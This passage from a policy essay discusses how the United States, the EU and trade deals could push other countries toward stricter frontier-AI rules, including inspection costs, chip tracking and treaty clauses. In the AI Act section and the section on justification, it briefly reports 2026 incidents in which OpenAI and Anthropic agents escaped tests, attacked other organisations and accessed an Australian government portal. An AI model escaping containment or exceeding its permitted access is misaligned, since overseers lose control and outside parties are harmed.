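The United States has the most leverage over chips, but it depends on foreign companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle set their own conditions, though Washington has taken the lead so far.

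American law already required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries before the rule of November 2026 added five more, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials could attach safety conditions to those licences. If the treaty required reports only on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the United States could still refuse chips to a Brazilian data centre unless the centre reported runs above 10²⁵ and admitted inspectors.

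The data centre would pay first. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the current rule presumes a chip supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers. A safety condition would probably work the same way. The host government would start paying when the United States asked it to investigate someone, as has happened in Malaysia.

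The condition could be built into the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adding a secure processor that could prove how an AI chip had been used or enforce agreed rules on its use. Their illustrative figures put the extra cost at 5 to 10 percent, so a company buying $1 billion of chips would pay another $50 million to $100 million. The processor might replace some inspections, but the buyer's government would have to trust that the design had no back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the processor together or each supply overlapping parts of it.

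Chip conditions have much less effect on China, America's main rival, which makes a growing number of its own chips and can retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, and China has previously banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chip conditions would therefore raise the minimum for Malaysia and Brazil but hardly for China.

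Export controls can also make a treaty easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate. The countries left without chips would then have little to bargain with.

### Access to the European market

The European Union has few frontier developers but about 450 million consumers. Its 2024 AI Act already contains the three duties of the modest minimum. A developer must notify the European Commission when it uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model. It must then test the model, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The law covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a threshold ten times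 as high, at 10²⁶ operations.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion.

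The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as 29 August. Some requests dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

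The summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, are a harder case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own internal research. If that argument fails, market access will give the EU little control over what a developer does before it has a product to sell.

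The Commission can go further by changing the computing threshold through secondary legislation. The European Parliament and member governments can object, but the American and South Korean governments have no vote, even though their companies will have to comply.

Developers pay first for the tests and paperwork, and the EU pays the officials who check them. This is better for other countries than a trade clause that their own officials have to enforce. Kenya may benefit without paying anything if a company sells the same tested model everywhere. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules worldwide than to make several versions, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect.

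A company can also withhold its models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming unpredictable rules. Checks on developers may also be weak. Three research and advocacy groups complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

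Other countries could copy the approach. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents to obey treaties, mentions that middle powers might make access to their markets conditional on agents meeting certain standards. India might manage this, but a small country probably couldn't, because a developer could afford to lose the customers there.

### Clauses in trade agreements

Under a trade clause, the weaker party has to change its own law and enforce it. The nearest model is Malaysia's promise, signed but not ratified, to align with American export controls. An AI version might require a country to keep its reporting threshold no higher than its partner's, perhaps even if the partner later lowers its own.

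The stronger party in the trade talks has the leverage, but the weaker party's government pays first. It has to draft a law, hire people who can judge a developer's safety tests, and investigate incidents. These costs aren't much lower in a small country. A government with only one developer near the threshold would still need staff who understand frontier models.

Unlike a stronger patent rule under TRIPS, such a promise wouldn't automatically extend to other countries' companies. But governments would probably still write one testing law for everyone, so other countries would get safer products from the deal without offering anything in return.

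Some earlier trade agreements could make a frontier AI minimum harder to enforce. Article 19.16 of the USMCA forbids the United States, Mexico and Canada from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling it, although a regulator may ask for the code in a specific investigation or inspection. Canada could still test a model by giving it tasks, but it would have more trouble requiring every American developer to hand over its training code before a sale. Negotiators wrote this limit on regulation to protect software companies, before governments were discussing tests for frontier models.

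### Lists and refused tests

The United States or the EU could also publish a list of countries that supervise AI badly. Private companies might do much of the harm to a listed country, as with FATF's grey list. Insurers could charge more to cover its AI products, and business customers could avoid them. According to The Vanguard USA, the United States may already add names to the Entity List in response to countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule.

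Refusing to recognise another country's tests would attract less attention. If a full set of tests cost $3 million and five markets each insisted on their own, a developer would pay $15 million to enter all five. OpenAI could easily afford the extra $12 million, but a start-up in Seoul or Abu Dhabi might give up on some of the markets. The start-up's government would then have a reason to fund a testing body that the stronger party would accept.

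A government that refuses may have honest reasons. Scher and Thiergart explain how hard it is to prove that the model in use is the one evaluators tested, and the science of evaluation is at an early stage. But a government that only wanted to protect its own developers could give the same reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

### An invented example: from three sites to twenty

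In this example, an international agency inspects every site that trains a model above the reporting threshold. With the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, it inspects three sites, two in the United States and one in China. The stronger states then get the threshold lowered to 10²⁵, which raises the number of sites to 20. Each site costs $2 million a year to inspect, so the annual total rises from $6 million to $40 million.

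The table shows who would pay the $40 million under three arrangements. The sites and costs are invented, but the assessed contributions follow the United Nations scale, on which the United States pays 22 percent and China about 20 percent.

| | United States (8 sites) | China (5 sites) | Malaysia (3 sites) | All other countries (4 sites) | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each host state pays | $16 million | $10 million | $6 million | $8 million | Nothing |
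| Assessed contributions | $8.8 million | $8 million | Under $0.2 million | About $23 million | Nothing |
| A fee on developers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $40 million |

If host states pay, Malaysia's bill rises from nothing to $6 million, which is what the whole system cost before. Malaysia earns money from its data centres and could tax them to cover this. But a government that pays for each site has a reason not to look hard for more.

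Malaysia would pay far less under assessed contributions. A least developed country would pay at most $4,000 under the 0.01 percent cap. Japan, which has no sites in the example, would pay nearly $3 million. It might accept this for the same reason that Denmark helps pay for nuclear inspections in Japan. Even the United States would pay $7.2 million less than if it covered its own sites. But members would have to approve a budget nearly seven times as large, and those that opposed the lower threshold could retaliate by keeping the budget flat.

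A fee makes the companies that create the risk pay for the inspections, but a flat fee is unfair to smaller companies. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. If each site does one run a year, a $2 million fee would add 14 percent to the cost of the smaller run and 1.4 percent to that of the larger one.

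The agency could charge by computing power instead. With three runs of 10²⁶ operations and 17 of 10²⁵, it would need to charge about $8.5 million for each large run and $850,000 for each small one, or roughly 6 percent of the computing cost in both cases. One problem is that developers would have a reason to keep runs just below the threshold. Another is that the agency would depend on money from the companies it inspected, as drug regulators in the United States and Europe already do.

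The best arrangement might be for developers to pay for inspections of the sites they declare and for governments to pay for the search for undeclared ones, because an agency can't charge a developer for a site it hasn't found.

### Why enforcement gets harder as the threshold falls

The $40 million covers only known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, who study how to verify agreements that limit computing power, divide the work into three jobs: stopping known sites from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from leaving the monitored system, and finding hidden chips. As the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails first. Monitoring known sites costs more because more companies become able to break the agreement, but it remains possible. Tracking new chips also remains possible because few factories make them.

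The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's reasons. The counts come from a 2023 study that they cite.

| Size in H100s | Power needed | What an observer sees | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
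| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This was a single small test, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. They think even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips might escape notice if somebody tried to hide it.

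At the training speed used above, about 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, and about 800 could complete a run of 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold in the example therefore shrinks the smallest site of concern from one roughly large enough for satellites to recognise to one that looks like a hotel.

Lowering the threshold also shifts more of the search to the host country's officials, whatever the treaty's terms on the inspection budget. The United States can photograph a building in Johor from space without asking Malaysia. But it needs the local power company to notice a suspicious electricity bill, and the load might resemble that of many ordinary businesses.

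Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began. That first search would still be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for.

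### Whether raising the minimum is justified

The best argument for a higher minimum is that AI developed in one country can cause harm in another. One of the OpenAI agents that went astray in 2026 gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Australia couldn't have prevented this by inspecting its own companies, because the developer was in California. Countries exposed to this kind of harm can fairly claim some say in how other countries test their models.

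A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations after about 27 months would only restore its original coverage. The weaker parties would then pay more for a standard no stricter than the original.

Companies that want to evade a rule also go where enforcement is weak. Chinese companies rented chips in South-east Asia when they could no longer buy them at home, and a developer that wanted to avoid testing could similarly rent chips where testing rules are poorly enforced.

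One objection to letting stronger states raise the minimum is that weaker states may be bound by rules they didn't agree to. Malaysia might vote for a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ and then have to accept a stricter one of 10²⁵ to keep its supply of chips. Another objection is that evaluators are scarce. If 50 governments each have to open a testing institute, they will compete with one another and with developers for the same few hundred specialists, and many of the institutes will be unable to check the reports they receive. A shared institute would need fewer specialists.

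Stronger states may also use safety as a pretext. It is useful to check whether a rule binds the stronger party's own companies. The AI Act does, since it applies to Mistral in Paris as well as to OpenAI, but the American chip rule exempts American companies from the country licences. The US government has a security reason for this, but a safety condition with the same exemption would deserve suspicion.

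These objections matter little for incident reporting, which costs almost nothing until something goes wrong, but they matter more for a requirement that every country test models itself.

### Pressure to weaken AI rules

So far the United States has pushed other governments harder to relax their AI rules than to adopt stricter ones on testing. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and objected to foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose models.

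In August 2025, President Trump used two of the routes described above when he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. That month, South Korea also promised the United States that its laws on digital services would not create unnecessary barriers for American companies.

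Much of this pressure was about taxes and online platforms, so it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, but it shows that the United States is willing to use trade and chips as leverage to change other countries' technology laws. The dispute continued in 2026. Bloomberg says the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions, since Trump has accused the EU of using its laws to target American companies.

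The EU has made some concessions. Certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems were supposed to start assessing the effects on people's fundamental rights in August 2026, but Uuk gives the date as 2 December 2027. European companies had also lobbied for delay, so American pressure doesn't fully explain it. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, took effect on time, and the Commission began using its new powers within weeks. A market as large as the EU can resist American pressure, but a country that sells a quarter of its exports to the United States may not be able to.

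American pressure could also change direction, and a country that relaxed its law to please one administration might have to tighten it again for the next. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. The EU now hopes that a weakened president will be easier to bring into a global agreement.

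A binding minimum would help weaker parties resist pressure to loosen their rules. If a treaty required incident reports, the United States and South Korea could not lawfully agree to drop them, because both would owe the duty to all the other parties. But the treaty would protect only the minimum. If it set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a country that had chosen a stricter threshold of 10²⁵ could still face pressure to raise it to 10²⁶.

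### Five clauses for a treaty

Negotiators could try to limit both kinds of pressure in the treaty. A ceiling on how strictly countries may regulate AI at home would be a mistake, because nobody knows which tests will matter in five years and developers would lobby hard for a low ceiling. A narrower clause could limit only what one party demands of another. For example, it might bar parties from refusing chips on AI safety grounds to any country that meets the minimum. This would help Malaysia considerably, but the United States would insist on a national security exception, and a broad one would let it continue much as before.

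A limit on what inspectors may see is more realistic. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies intrusive monitoring as an obstacle to agreements because such monitoring can reveal sensitive information. Nuclear inspections already restrict access for this reason.

*Collective adjustment* would let the parties change the threshold by vote instead of negotiating a new treaty. Aarne and Petrie also think governments should monitor such thresholds and renegotiate them. The vote could use the Montreal Protocol's double majority, with one group for countries that host large training runs and another for everyone else. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto, and they would be unlikely to join without one. Either country could still demand more in bilateral talks, but it could no longer claim that the treaty was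 impossible to update.

*Cost-sharing* looks like the best value of the five. The $40 million in the example is about a quarter of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification each year. The clause should require any vote to lower the threshold to decide the funding as well, so that countries can't order inspections for others to pay for. Funding promises can weaken over time, as the Multilateral Fund's latest budget shows, so a weaker party would need the right to suspend the additional duty if the money didn't arrive, much as the Montreal Protocol lets developing countries plead inadequate funding.

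*Duties scaled to capacity* would spare most countries nearly all the work. A country without a large data centre might only have to name a contact point and report incidents. Full duties could begin at, say, 10,000 advanced chips, a threshold that outsiders could probably check. Duties should depend on chips rather than national income, because the United Arab Emirates and a much poorer country with the same chips could host the same training run. Someone would have to review the exemptions every year, so that no country could keep one as long as Saudi Arabia kept its small quantities protocol.

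*Expiry* would counter the ratchet, since an added obligation would lapse unless both sides renewed it. Few treaties offer a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol. None of them lists conditions that would end it altogether. For a treaty that limits training runs, Finke recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. A party could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so the other parties would have some time to react if an outsider began to catch up.

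A fixed term doesn't guarantee that an obligation will end. The NPT had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. For AI, it would make sense to make the basic minimum permanent and let added obligations expire after perhaps five years. To renew them, the stronger party would have to justify its demand again, with better evidence about whether they had made anyone safer. But it would have another chance to threaten the weaker party's chip supply, and could demand more than before.
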